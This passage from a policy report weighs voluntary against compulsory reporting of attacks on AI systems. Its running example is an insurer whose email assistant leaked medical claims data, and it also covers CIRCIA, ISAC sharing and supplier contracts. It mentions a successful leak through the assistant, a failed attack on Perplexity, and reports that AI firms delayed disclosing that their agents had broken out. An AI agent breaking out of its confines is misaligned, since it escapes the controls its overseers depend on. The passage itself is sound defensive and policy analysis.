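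None of the AI laws would require the insurer to report the leak from its email assistant, because the insurer uses the model but did not develop it. The CIRCIA rule could, since financial services is one of the 16 sectors and a leak of medical claims may be a substantial loss of confidentiality. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) reports that the rule was under final review on 1 October and will probably take effect in early 2027. None of these laws would require anyone to report a failed attack, such as the one on Perplexity, although its method may be just as useful to know about.

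### What voluntary and compulsory reporting have produced

Voluntary sharing can produce a large volume of information. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. These figures do not measure how many attacks the information stopped.

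A few detailed voluntary reports have had more traceable effects. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face because it had read Hugging Face's public notice, and Anthropic found its own three incidents after reading OpenAI's report. No deadline in the AI laws would have produced these results much faster. But voluntary reporting also lets companies choose when to disclose. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI firms often waited weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found out. On 12 November the task force discussed national standards for developers to report such incidents.

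Compulsory reporting is better at showing how common attacks are. The insurer's decision about whether employees should approve outgoing email depended partly on whether its peers reported all successful attacks or only one in four. If they had a duty to report and most of them obeyed it, a count would replace much of that guess. State laws on data breaches have already given researchers enough reports to estimate how many are still to come. The AI laws are too new for a similar judgement, and California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

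A reporting duty works only if somebody can collect and use the reports. MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness* (2026) reports that the law required two US agencies to give CISA continuous, real-time information about threats to food companies. Neither did, and both blamed a lack of staff and money. The food industry's voluntary ISAC counted 295 reported ransomware incidents in 2025, up from 167 in 2023. The agencies' failure shows that Congress can create a duty without getting the information, though it doesn't prove that companies would disobey a similar law.

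Mandatory reporting may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Under the CIRCIA rule, the 72-hour reporting period begins when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. A company that keeps no record of its assistant's prompts will form that belief less often than one that does.

These weaknesses are a reason to require a short report of the basic facts, followed by voluntary sharing of the technical detail. To count incidents, a regulator needs the date, the type of system, the kind of attack and the harm. Another insurer needs the method, preferably the same day, and the victim's lawyers will probably release it more readily if they know it cannot be used against the company. To be useful for attacks on AI, the compulsory report should also cover serious break-ins that have not yet hurt anyone, as the EU's code does for stolen weights.

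The insurer does not have to wait for lawmakers to agree on such a system. If it discovers another leak, it can send each recipient the part that recipient can use.

| Recipient | What to send | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| The ISAC | The wording of the email and how the data left | Warn similar insurers |
| The assistant's supplier | Full technical records, without customers' claims | Repair the product and check other customers |
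| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | An anonymised account of the technique | Inform members in other industries |
| CISA, once the rule applies | The required facts within 72 hours | Compare the case with others and warn more widely |

The insurer can also create a reporting duty by contract. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The insurer could require its supplier to report within 24 hours any break-in that might affect the assistant, even if it caused no harm, and to keep the logs needed to investigate it.
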